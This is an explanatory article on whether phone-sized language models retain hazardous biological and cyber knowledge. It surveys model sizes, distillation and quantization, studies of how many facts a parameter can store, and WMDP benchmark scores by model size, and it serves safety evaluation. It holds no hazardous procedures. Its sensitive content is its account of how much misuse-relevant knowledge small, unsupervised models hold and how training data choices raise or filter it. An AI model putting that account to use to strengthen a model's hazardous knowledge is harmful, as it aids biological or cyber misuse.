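# Hazardous biological and cyber knowledge in phone-sized language models

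## What phone-sized models are and what counts as hazardous knowledge

A phone-sized language model is an AI model that reads and writes text and is small enough to run on a phone without a network connection. The term covers models of roughly one to four billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), or up to about eight billion if heavily compressed. Phones and laptops use such models to summarise messages, rewrite emails and take dictation. The largest models run in data centres, and researchers have long studied whether those could help someone mount a biological attack or break into computer systems. Part of the worry is that large models have learned specific facts from the technical literature that a person would otherwise need training or a long search to find.

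Apple announced a three-billion-parameter model for its devices in June 2026, and according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, the company distilled it from Google's Gemini models. Distillation means training a small model to imitate a large one. A company that ships a distilled model on millions of phones may have released a competent writing aid that has lost nearly all the specialist detail of the original. The model may instead still hold enough of that detail to matter, or it may have lost the detail but kept the ability to reason about it.

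### Parameters, and how facts get into them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through layers that multiply them by the model's parameters and add the results, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest of Google DeepMind's current Gemma models, has 35 layers and a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens.

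A model's parameters start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model learns facts through these shifts, and nobody enters the facts directly. For example, "Paris" follows "The capital of France is" in so many documents that the shifts add up, and eventually the model completes the sentence reliably.

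The lift angle of an obscure 1950s watch movement is a number that a repairer enters into a timing machine so it can calculate how far the balance wheel swings. Perhaps three web pages give it. Each time the fact appears in training is one exposure, and after only a handful of exposures a model learns it weakly and can lose it when training on later text. A fact that appears in so few documents is called a long-tail fact, and the dispute over small models is largely about what happens to such facts.

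### How makers build a small model

The process just described is called pretraining. Google pretrained Gemma 4 on web documents, code, images and audio up to January 2025, and used 4,096 of its chips for the smallest model, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Further training then turns a program that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

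Distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from a large finished one (the teacher), can be used at either stage. In sequence distillation, the student trains on text the teacher writes. In logit distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which gives it more information than text alone. The choice between the two may affect which rare facts the student learns. Companies disclose little about this step. Apple's own announcement mentions only a collaboration with Google. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* quotes Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, describing the approach as "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini," but Apple has not specified which Gemini models served as teachers.

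The last technique is quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, such as four or two instead of sixteen. Microsoft's *Phi Silica, small but mighty on-device SLM* (2024) describes rounding the parameters of the company's Windows model after training. Apple and Google use quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the parameters can settle at values that still work once rounded.

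A model that works offline must be stored in full on its owner's device, along with whatever the device needs to read it, so it is prudent to assume that a determined owner can copy the model's parameters (also called weights). Whether owners can do this matters little for Google's phone model, because Google builds it on Gemma 4, which anyone may download (Chou and Chang, 2026, *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*).

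### The models of late 2026

Google (2026) reported that Gemini Nano, its model for Android, was available on over 140 million devices by April 2026. The fourth version, Nano 4, reached its first phones that summer, the Pixel 11 series and three Samsung foldables, according to Li's *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* (2026). Of its two variants, Nano 4 Fast derives from Gemma 4 E2B and Nano 4 Full from the larger E4B, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026).

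Apple's 2026 on-device models are AFM 3 Core and the much larger AFM 3 Core Advanced, which needs a recent high-end iPhone or a Mac. Microsoft builds Phi Silica into Windows. VentureBeat reported its size as 3.3 billion parameters when it launched for laptops with a dedicated AI chip, and Microsoft has since extended it to PCs without one.

Other models are open-weight, meaning their makers publish the parameters for anyone to run. Alibaba released four small ones in March 2026 under the name Qwen3.5, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) estimates that the four-billion-parameter version needs roughly 3 GB of memory at four bits per parameter. In July, PrismML, a company that specialises in extreme compression, announced a 27-billion-parameter model compressed to 3.9 GB, which fits on an iPhone 17 Pro (*Announcing Bonsai 27B*, 2026). An app on an iPhone with 12 GB of memory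 can use only about 6 GB of it.

| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | none given at launch | Apple |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion total, 1 to 4 billion active | none given at launch | Apple |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 billion total, 2.3 billion "effective" | mix of 2 and 4 | Google DeepMind; *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion total, 4.5 billion "effective" | mix of 2 and 4 | Google DeepMind; *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
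| Phi Silica | 3.3 billion | 4, with a few parts at 8 | VentureBeat; Microsoft |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 billion | 16 as released | Artificial Analysis |
| Bonsai 27B, 1-bit version | 27 billion | 1.125 | PrismML |

The bit widths for Gemma are those of the mobile version that Google publishes. Gemini Nano 4 may use different ones, since Google promised to optimise it further. The best guide to Apple's current model is the previous generation, its 2025 on-device model. According to *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*, that model also had about three billion parameters and used two bits for each, except in the table that converts tokens to numbers, where it used four.

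Several rows give two parameter counts, total and active. A dense model, such as AFM 3 Core, uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts and uses only some of them for each token. Google's laptop-class Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 25.2 billion parameters in total, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. It uses 8 of 128 experts at a time, plus one that always runs. The model therefore runs almost as fast as a four-billion-parameter model, but the computer normally has to keep all 25.2 billion parameters in working memory.

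Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced avoids that last requirement by keeping the full model in the phone's flash storage, which has more space than working memory but is slower. Fetching new experts from flash for every token would take too long, so a small part of the model selects a set of experts based on the request and loads only those into working memory. It updates the selection periodically as the model generates its answer. Each step uses at most four billion of the model's twenty billion parameters.

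Google's "effective" parameter count excludes large tables in E2B and E4B that hold an entry for every token at every layer. Google leaves them out because the model looks up entries in them but does little other arithmetic with them. Published memory figures can mislead for the same reason. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists E2B at 4.6 GB at sixteen bits, which is the size of its 2.3 billion effective parameters rather than all 5.1 billion. It lists the mobile version at 0.8 GB, while Google's developer pages list the downloadable file at 2.58 GB.

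Total parameters are a better starting point than active parameters for estimating a model's knowledge capacity, the amount of factual information it can store. Active parameters govern speed and battery life, but a fact can be stored in any parameter that some request brings into use. It is less clear whether a lookup table holds facts as well as an ordinary layer does. By total parameters, AFM 3 Core Advanced and Bonsai 27B are not phone-sized models, even though they run on phones, so conclusions about three-billion-parameter models may not apply to them.

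Size is also a poor guide to ability when comparing models released at different times. For *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri of the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, collected scores for over 5,000 open models on six standard tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. The model size needed for an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri concedes that developers may tune models to such tests, so some of the gain may not show up in real use. The average also combines knowledge with skill, and the difference between the two matters for misuse.

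### What makes knowledge hazardous

Hazardous knowledge is technical knowledge that has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious biological or cyber harm. Vaccine researchers need to understand how pathogens spread, and people who defend networks need to understand how software fails, so a developer who removes such material from a model also makes it less useful to honest users.

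The definition is narrower than what AI companies usually mean by dangerous content, and narrower than the range of harms Puri considered. Google's policy for Gemma also covers the promotion of suicide, hate speech and harassment, none of which depends on technical knowledge. Puri estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, sexual extortion, voice-cloning fraud and similar campaigns, and found nearly all of them within reach of consumer hardware, assuming that models under 30 billion parameters do the work well enough. Those campaigns need fluent text and convincing audio, and a model could write the text without knowing any rare facts about biology.

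Knowledge also varies in how hazardous it is. Much of the relevant science is in undergraduate textbooks, and a model of almost any size will have been trained on it many times. The harder cases are facts that specialists use but few documents state.

### Facts, procedural skill and hands-on know-how

Someone who wants help from a model may lack any of three things, and watch repair shows how different they are.

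Specific facts are details such as the lift angle of that 1950s watch movement, the part number of its mainspring, and the grade of oil its maker recommended for each pivot. Someone who doesn't know these facts can't work them out by reasoning, but can find them immediately in a service sheet.

Procedural skill is the ability to carry out a kind of task. When a watch suddenly starts gaining ten minutes a day, a good repairer suspects that the balance spring has become magnetised, thinks of a simple test, and knows what to check next if the test is negative. The repairer can do this with watches they have never seen. The corresponding skills in a language model are reasoning, planning, writing code and finding faults.

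Hands-on know-how is a feel for the work. In watchmaking, it includes knowing how hard to press with the tweezers, how small a drop of oil to use, and how far a spring will bend before it is ruined. Books describe all this, but beginners who have read them still ruin springs. A model that accepts pictures, as both small Gemma models do, might coach a beginner somewhat better than a book can, but the beginner still has to practise.

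Laboratory biology requires a lot of hands-on work, while attacking software requires very little, because most of the work is reading and writing text on a computer, which is what language models do. A reason to think the risk is low in one field may therefore not apply to the other.

Small models can gain procedural skill without gaining much factual knowledge. Qwen3.5 4B scored 27 on Artificial Analysis's general index of ability, while its predecessor of the same size scored 18. On the firm's test of factual knowledge, its accuracy was 12.8%, compared with 12.7% for the predecessor. Some of the gain in ability came from longer reasoning. The model wrote about 240 million tokens to complete the index, while a model from the same family nearly seven times its size wrote 98 million. Longer reasoning evidently helps a model solve problems but does little to supply facts it hasn't stored.

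Google's figures support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Gemma 4 E2B scores higher than the older Gemma 3 27B on competition mathematics, 37.5% to 20.8%, and on coding, 44.0% to 29.1%. It scores lower on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, 60.0% to 67.6%. However, the older model answered without first writing out its reasoning, which probably explains much of its deficit in mathematics.

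Four views compete over what this means for misuse:

- Rare technical facts do not fit in a model of a few billion parameters, so shrinking a large model removes most of what made it a concern.
- Small models already know enough to be a concern, as their scores on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge adjacent to biological, chemical and cyber harm, indicate.
- Reasoning skills matter more than stored facts, because a model that can plan, write code and make sense of documents can work with facts that the user finds elsewhere.
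- Hands-on skill and access to materials limit misuse more than any model does, whatever its size.

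## The view that rare technical facts do not fit in small models

A model that gives the right lift angle for an old watch movement must have stored it, which uses some of its parameters. Each additional unrelated fact uses more, whereas a model that has learned long division can divide any two numbers without storing each answer.

The largest models have hundreds of times as many parameters as a phone-sized model. According to the first of the four views, the small model therefore lacks most of the facts that the largest models contain. The missing facts are the ones that appear least often in its training text, which include many details that only specialists use.

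Researchers have tested the argument in two ways. Some train models on a known quantity of invented facts and calculate how much each model retains. Others ask already trained models of many sizes about increasingly obscure facts.

### How much a parameter can hold

Researchers measure stored information in bits. One bit is enough to pick between two equally likely answers, and each additional bit doubles the number of possible answers. Nine bits can therefore pick out one answer among 512, which is about enough to record the year a university opened.

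In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people. A program drew each person's birth date from 67,200 possibilities, birth city from 200, university from 300, field of study from 100 and employer from 263. Specifying all of these takes about 47 bits. Each person also had a place of work, which adds no bits because the employer determines it. The program wrote these details up as short English biographies, varying the sentences and their order each time so that a model could not simply memorise one paragraph per person. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on only these biographies. They used how well each model predicted the details to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored, then divided that by its number of parameters.

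Models of different sizes, depths and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared only 100 times. A single pass through the training data can repeat a fact many times. One pass through Wikipedia, for example, might state the capital of the United States 1,000 times. After some further training, the models could also use the stored facts to answer questions about the invented people or compare their birthdays.

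In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured a different quantity and got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on strings of random tokens, which contain no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. If each token comes from a list of 1,024, recording it takes 10 bits. If the trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, recording it with the model's help takes only 1 bit, which saves 9. They added up these savings over the whole dataset, and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped rising.

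That total is a model's raw storage. A model in this experiment sees each string in the same form every time, and never has to learn English, connect a name with an attribute or answer a question. The 2-bit figure is therefore a better guide to how many usable facts a model can hold. Raw storage also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 or 0.83 bits per parameter, depending on how one fits the line, from a similar experiment with random labels.

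Real training text is many times larger than any of these capacities. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 GB on disk, trained on about 7 TB of text. In their own experiments with real text, models memorised specific details until they reached capacity, and then general patterns began to displace those details. This is roughly what the first view predicts for specialist facts.

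Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained models of up to half a billion parameters on real facts, such as founding dates and legal representatives, from a commercial table of 10 million companies. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on and still reproduce at least 95% of them exactly. Capacity grew in direct proportion to model size. It also grew with the number of passes through the facts, up to about 1,000. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models memorised almost nothing to that standard.

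They found the same straight-line relationship when they repeated the experiment on Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. They estimated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise all of it in 100 passes. At that rate, a model with 3 billion parameters would hold about 45 million of the facts, or 0.3%.

Two other findings by Lu and colleagues suggest that models have particular trouble retaining rare facts. First, models store restatements wastefully. Training a model to name a company's legal representative and also to name the company from the representative took up as much capacity as two unrelated facts would have, though closely related details of the same company, such as its type and the code for that type, did share space. Real text states facts in many forms, so a fact may take up more than its minimum number of bits. Second, facts a model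 learned later overwrote those it had learned earlier, which is a greater problem for rare facts because they may not reappear in training as soon as common ones do.

The most recent measurements seem at first to contradict the straight-line relationship. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest transformer (the standard design for language models) that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly. They tuned the training more thoroughly than earlier researchers had and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times. The model's width, the number of values representing each token, had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, the layers that process the tokens needed 4,617 parameters, fewer than one for every ten facts.

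Basareh and colleagues gave every entity in their facts its own token, so the table that converts tokens to numbers grew with the dataset until it held 99% of all the parameters. Once they counted the table, their models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter at the six largest dataset sizes, with signs of levelling off. This is very close to what Allen-Zhu and Li found, despite up to 40 times as many exposures. It is unknown whether the pattern continues beyond 50,000 synthetic facts. The result is also tentative evidence that lookup tables can hold a good share of a model's facts. This matters for Google's small Gemma models, although their tables have entries for pieces of words rather than for whole entities.

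### What models of different sizes can recall

Experiments with invented facts give an upper limit, and a finished model may fall well short of it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measured what finished models know. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, assembled 1,400 short factual questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. OpenAI's GPT-5 supplied 401 of them, mostly easy ones, another 557 came from Wikidata, and 97 were added by hand. The remaining 345 asked for a particular computer scientist's field and, as proof, a paper, system, institution or co-author. Li excluded questions whose answers a model could calculate.

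The tiers are based on how six models of increasing size answered the questions. For example, a question went into tier 3 if a 32-billion-parameter model answered it correctly and a 7-billion-parameter model did not. Tier 7 contains the questions that none of the six answered correctly. Tier 1 includes a question about the capital of Norway, tier 3 one about the founding year of Hunan Normal University, and tier 5 one about the founding year of the town of Eliot in Maine. A typical tier-7 question is which country contains Tadekho Hill. The models had to answer without multiple-choice options, and refusals and wrong answers both scored zero.

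Li then compared the scores and sizes of 93 open models from 19 makers. The models had between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The average score over the seven tiers rose by about 15.9 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores between models. On the fitted line, a model with 3 billion parameters scores about 32% and one with a trillion scores about 72%.

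The table breaks down Li's results for six of the models by tier, to show where the difference lies. Each score is the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

| Model | Parameters | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 47 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 95 | 88 | 31 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
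| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 98 | 79 | 26 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 97 | 96 | 51 | 26 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71 billion | 99 | 99 | 81 | 57 | 22 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion total | 99 | 99 | 96 | 89 | 64 | 23 | 10 |

Eight of the models have two to four billion parameters, as do many of the models in phones. They scored 72% to 89% on the tier-2 questions, 17% to 40% on tier 3 and 5% to 11% on tier 4. Models with fewer than one billion parameters scored 3% to 13% on tier 3.

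Some of the correct answers at the bottom of the range are probably luck. Gemma 3 4B did better on tier 7 than on tier 6, which knowledge alone would not explain. It almost never declines to answer, and a guess at the country of an obscure hill is sometimes right. Refusals could lower scores by hiding facts stored in a model, but they are unlikely to be the main reason small models score so low. Llama 3.2 3B declined about 70% of the tier-4 questions and Gemma 3 4B only about 2%, yet both got 7% right.

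Scores can rise with the logarithm of a model's size while storage rises in direct proportion to it, if rare facts vastly outnumber common ones. A model with ten times as many parameters can hold about ten times as many facts. If facts that are ten times rarer are also about ten times as numerous, the extra space only lets the model reach facts about ten times rarer. Kandpal and colleagues had found this pattern in 2023 in BLOOM, a family of open models. Li reports that BLOOM's accuracy on rare facts rose with the logarithm of size, with an almost perfect fit.

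The exact figure of 15.9 points depends partly on the test's design. Li sorted the questions into tiers by whether models of particular sizes could answer them, and those sizes are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. This pushes the average score towards a straight line, and other questions would have given a different slope. It is more impressive that models from 19 makers, trained on different data, lie close to the same line.

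Li's results also support using total rather than active parameters to judge what a mixture-of-experts model knows. Across 41 such models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. In Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier experiments with invented biographies, a model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet an ordinary model of the same total size could store only 1.3 times as much. On Li's trend line, a 20-billion-parameter model such as Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced would score about 45%, compared with 32% for a 3-billion-parameter model.

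### The outside check and the revision

Benjamin and Lawrence, who post on the forum LessWrong as Sturb and LawrenceC, checked the first version of Li's paper by rerunning its code. That version subtracted a mark for each wrong answer. Under the scoring described in the paper, a model's score on a tier could fall below zero, but the code raised negative scores to zero. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess a lot. Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about computer scientists, which they flagged because another researcher had the same name.

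These problems mattered a great deal for Li's original purpose, which was to estimate model sizes that developers keep secret. Li had put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. After the two corrections, the same method gave about 1.5 trillion, a number Benjamin and Lawrence did not trust either. Li then revised the paper, removing the penalty for wrong answers and 89 of the questions. The results described here come from the revised version, which puts GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

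The findings that matter for small models held up much better. Benjamin and Lawrence tried many variations of the analysis, and in all of them scores rose with the logarithm of size and did not improve noticeably over time. They agreed that total parameters predict knowledge better than active ones, but thought Li had overstated the gap. Most of the mixture-of-experts models have similar numbers of active parameters, so it is hard to predict anything from that number. When they compared how far each measure missed a model's true size, the error for active parameters was only about 13% larger.

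None of the test's tiers covers the kind of specialist knowledge that could be hazardous, and all the questions in the three hardest tiers come from Wikidata or concern computer scientists. The results probably apply to obscure laboratory facts too, since a model can't derive them any more than it can derive the founding year of an obscure town, but this is an inference. The test is also imprecise for individual models, because Li's estimate of a model's size from its score can easily be off by a factor of three.

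### Newer models and longer reasoning

Small models have improved quickly, but Li found no clear gain in factual knowledge among models of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual scores at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that demand a lot of reasoning, the gain at a fixed size was about 2 points a month, based on scores that developers had published for 30 models. On SimpleQA, a purely factual test, the gain was 0.03 points a month, though only ten models had published scores.

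This strongly supports the first view. The "Densing Law" claims that models need ever fewer parameters for the same ability. If facts also took up less space with every generation of models, as skills apparently do, Li's scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. The same split between skills and facts appeared in Qwen3.5 4B, which was much more able than its predecessor but hardly more accurate on facts.

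Slow progress is still possible. The upper end of Li's confidence interval is 0.33 points a month, or about 4 points a year, which is as much as a model would gain from becoming almost 1.8 times as large. When Li left out the models below one billion parameters, the estimate rose to 0.2 points a month and came close to statistical significance. A few more years of data could therefore reveal an improvement hidden by noise in the present data, though it would be far slower than the improvement in reasoning.

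Letting a model reason step by step before it answers doesn't help much either. Li compared 30 pairs of models that differed only in whether this mode was on. Reasoning added 2.3 points on average and helped in 18 of the pairs. The gains were largest in tiers 3 and 4 and vanished in tier 7. Li argues that reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it has stored but can't create new ones.

The pairs in this average range from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. Li attributes many of the losses to models refusing more often when they reason. The open models in these pairs all have at least 80 billion parameters, so the effect on phone-sized models could differ.

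### Whether there is room for one specialist field

This shows that a small model must leave out most rare facts, but it may still contain the rare facts of a given field. Only a few narrow fields matter for misuse.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters can hold 6 billion bits. Suppose a specialist field, such as the repair of old watches, consists of 100,000 facts of 50 bits each. This is generous, since 47 bits were enough for all the details of one of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. The whole field would need 5 million bits, less than 0.1% of the model's capacity.

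The answer holds under more pessimistic assumptions. At 1 bit per parameter, the figure for facts with 100 exposures, the field would take up less than 0.2% of the model's capacity. By Lu and colleagues' estimate, a model of this size could memorise 45 million facts in 100 passes, and 100,000 facts are about 0.2% of that. Quantization lowers capacity further, but not by a factor of hundreds at the bit widths in common use. Limited capacity alone therefore doesn't rule out any narrow field for a phone-sized model.

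Small models do badly on obscure questions because they have room for any one field but not for all of them. Wikidata alone contains 15 billion facts, so a model with a capacity of 6 billion bits would have less than half a bit for each. In ordinary training, which facts a model stores depends mostly on how often each one appears, and a larger model has room for rarer ones. It may also learn more from each exposure. Li cites a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues, who found that models with 7 billion parameters acquired facts much more effectively than models with 1 billion.

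Whether a model learns a fact depends on how often the training text states that fact, which can be much less often than it mentions the subject. Li found this in the questions about bridges, universities and other entities in Wikidata. For the best-known entities, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right year only 47% of the time. For the most obscure, the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened. By the same logic, a model may be able to describe a famous watch in detail but be unable to give its lift angle.

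The amount of informal writing about a field seems to matter too. Models recognised 44% of the researchers in programming languages but only 18% of those in computer architecture, even though the architecture researchers had more citations on average. Li suspects that tutorials, blog posts and software documentation explain the difference, but did not measure them.

Other text in the training data makes rare facts harder to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with junk text, so that only one token in eight was useful. With 100 exposures per useful fact, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. That leaves about a twentieth of a bit per parameter, or 150 million bits in a model with 3 billion parameters. This is still 30 times what the watch-repair field needs, but those bits would also have to hold every other useful field.

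The same experiment shows that a maker can greatly reduce this loss through its choice of data. The loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 3 when each useful fact appeared 300 times, and to a factor of 1.3 when it appeared 1,000 times. Putting a marker, much like the name of a website, in front of the useful text reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 with only 100 exposures. The model learned from the marker to favour that text without being told which text was valuable.

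Finished models of similar size also differ a good deal in what they know. In Li's test, Mistral's Ministral 3B correctly answered 40% of the tier-3 questions, while the slightly larger Gemma 3 4B correctly answered 26%. Size clearly doesn't explain the gap, and refusals don't either, since neither model declined more than a few questions. Li's data can't show whether the cause was the choice of training text or some other part of the training.

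A maker could therefore give a phone-sized model unusually detailed knowledge of one specialist field by training it on more of that field's literature, perhaps to build a good assistant for people who work in it. Someone else could do the same later through further training. A maker could also filter the literature out of the training data. Filtering should work particularly well on rare facts, because removing a fact that appears in only three documents requires removing only those three.

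## The view that small models already know enough to be a concern

According to the second view, small models have already learned enough specialist facts to matter, which is a stronger claim than that they have room for them. The main evidence is a public multiple-choice test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Models with three or four billion parameters answer roughly 60% to 68% of its biology questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 82% in 2024.

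People who hold this view point to scores on WMDP, which experts wrote so that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. Small models don't get low scores, so nobody can assume they lack that knowledge. They are also harder to control than large ones. A company that discovers a problem with a model in its data centre can retrain it, monitor its users or switch it off, but it can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's laptop. On this view, companies and governments that test only the largest models are overlooking unsupervised models that have much of the same knowledge.

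### What WMDP asks

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions that cost over $200,000 to develop. The team came from the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and more than a dozen universities and companies. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists fewer biology and chemistry questions than the original paper, so different studies may not have used exactly the same questions.

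The 1,520 biology questions cover virology, genetic methods, and the history of biological weapons, among other topics. Another 412 questions cover chemistry. The 2,225 cyber questions follow the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a system after a break-in. Nearly half of them (1,090) require the model to interpret machine code, a program function or network traffic, which tests skill at least as much as memory.

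A public list of dangerous facts would help the people the test is meant to guard against, so the team asked about facts close to the dangerous ones, which they call precursors, neighbours and components. Similarly, a watchmaker could gauge whether a rival was able to copy a secret movement, without revealing its design, by asking about the older movement it grew out of (a precursor), a similar movement from another firm (a neighbour), or one of its standard parts (a component). The rival could hardly copy the movement without knowing any of this, but knowing all of it might not be enough.

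Li and colleagues also treat a low WMDP score as more informative than a high one. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. They suggest that regulators could use a threshold score to decide which models need fuller testing, for instance by biosecurity experts who try to misuse them.

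The team also checked whether nearby facts are a good stand-in for the sensitive ones. They gave two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, 122 biology questions that they had removed during screening as too sensitive to publish. Both models did about as well on these as on the public questions. This is important evidence for the second view, because Zephyr-7B is small enough to run on a phone when heavily compressed. However, with only 122 questions, a score can easily be off by eight points in either direction. The removed questions also had the same format as the public ones, so a model that was good at guessing would have done well on both.

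Some of the public questions are less worrying than the test's name implies. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that a manual check of 128 cyber questions found 20 that did not test dangerous knowledge, and these tended to be the more basic ones. In biology, Li and colleagues concede that a person with little skill could find much of the material on building pathogens through routine online searches. A model that has learned this material saves its user some time but may not tell them anything they couldn't have found themselves.

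### Scores by model size

Many of the published scores for small models come from research on unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose a body of knowledge. Researchers test each model before unlearning, and those scores show what ordinary models know. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) reports such scores for 78 general-purpose models, and *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) adds some newer models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested several open models for comparison with their own.

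The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. Where the last column is empty, the figures come from *Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*. A dash means the source gives no score.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Biology | Cyber | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 0.5 | 43.1 | 31.5 | |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 | 52.8 | 32.8 | |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 1.6 | 48.8 | 33.5 | |
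| Gemma 1.1 2B | 2 | 48.8 | 35.3 | |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 | 60.3 | 37.6 | |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 62.3 | 39.5 | *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* |
| Phi-3-mini (4k version) | 3.8 | 67.8 | 45.2 | |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 61.0 | – | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 4 | 63.9 | – | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | 55.0 | 35.1 | |
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 65.5 | 42.9 | Li and colleagues |
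| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 7 | 66.4 | – | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8 | 72.9 | 47.7 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 69.8 | 44.2 | *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 | 72.4 | – | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | – | 58 | *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* |
| Code World Model | 32 | 78.1 | 63.6 | Meta |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 | 81.5 | 60.1 | *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* |
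| Llama 2 70B | 70 | 66.7 | 41.3 | |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 total | 86.3 | 61.4 | Meta |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 81.6 | 51.8 | Li and colleagues |

Researchers run the test in different ways. Li and colleagues showed the model a question with four options and counted the letter from A to D that it gave the highest probability as its answer. With this method, the model can't refuse or write out its reasoning first. Meta instead let models write at length before answering, which probably helps most on questions that require reasoning.

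Three of the studies tested Zephyr-7B, so its scores give an idea of how much such differences matter. Its biology scores were 65.5%, 64.2% and 64.5%, and its cyber scores were 42.9%, 43.1% and 44.6%. Gaps of a point or two in the table therefore mean little. Gemma 2 9B's cyber score of 58% is ten points above the best that *Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* reports for any general-purpose model of seven to nine billion parameters. But the study that reported the 58% used its own multiple-choice procedure, so the gap may not reflect better knowledge of security.

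Correcting for guessing makes the scores easier to interpret. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest, it will score *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*). By this formula, Gemma 3 4B Instruct can answer about 52% of the biology questions without guessing, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 63% and gpt-oss-120b 82%. Llama 3.2 3B can answer only 19% of the cyber questions. These estimates are probably too high, because a model that can rule out one or two wrong options does better than chance.

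The smallest models' scores are weak evidence that they know any specialist biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. Several models under about two billion parameters score below that or only a little above it.

This view is much stronger for models of three to four billion parameters. Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model from 2024, beat Llama 2 70B, a model about eighteen times its size, on both the biology and cyber parts of the test. Its score, corrected for guessing, was about three-quarters of GPT-4's on each part. The reasons for testing GPT-4 for hazardous knowledge therefore seem to apply to Phi-3-mini too.

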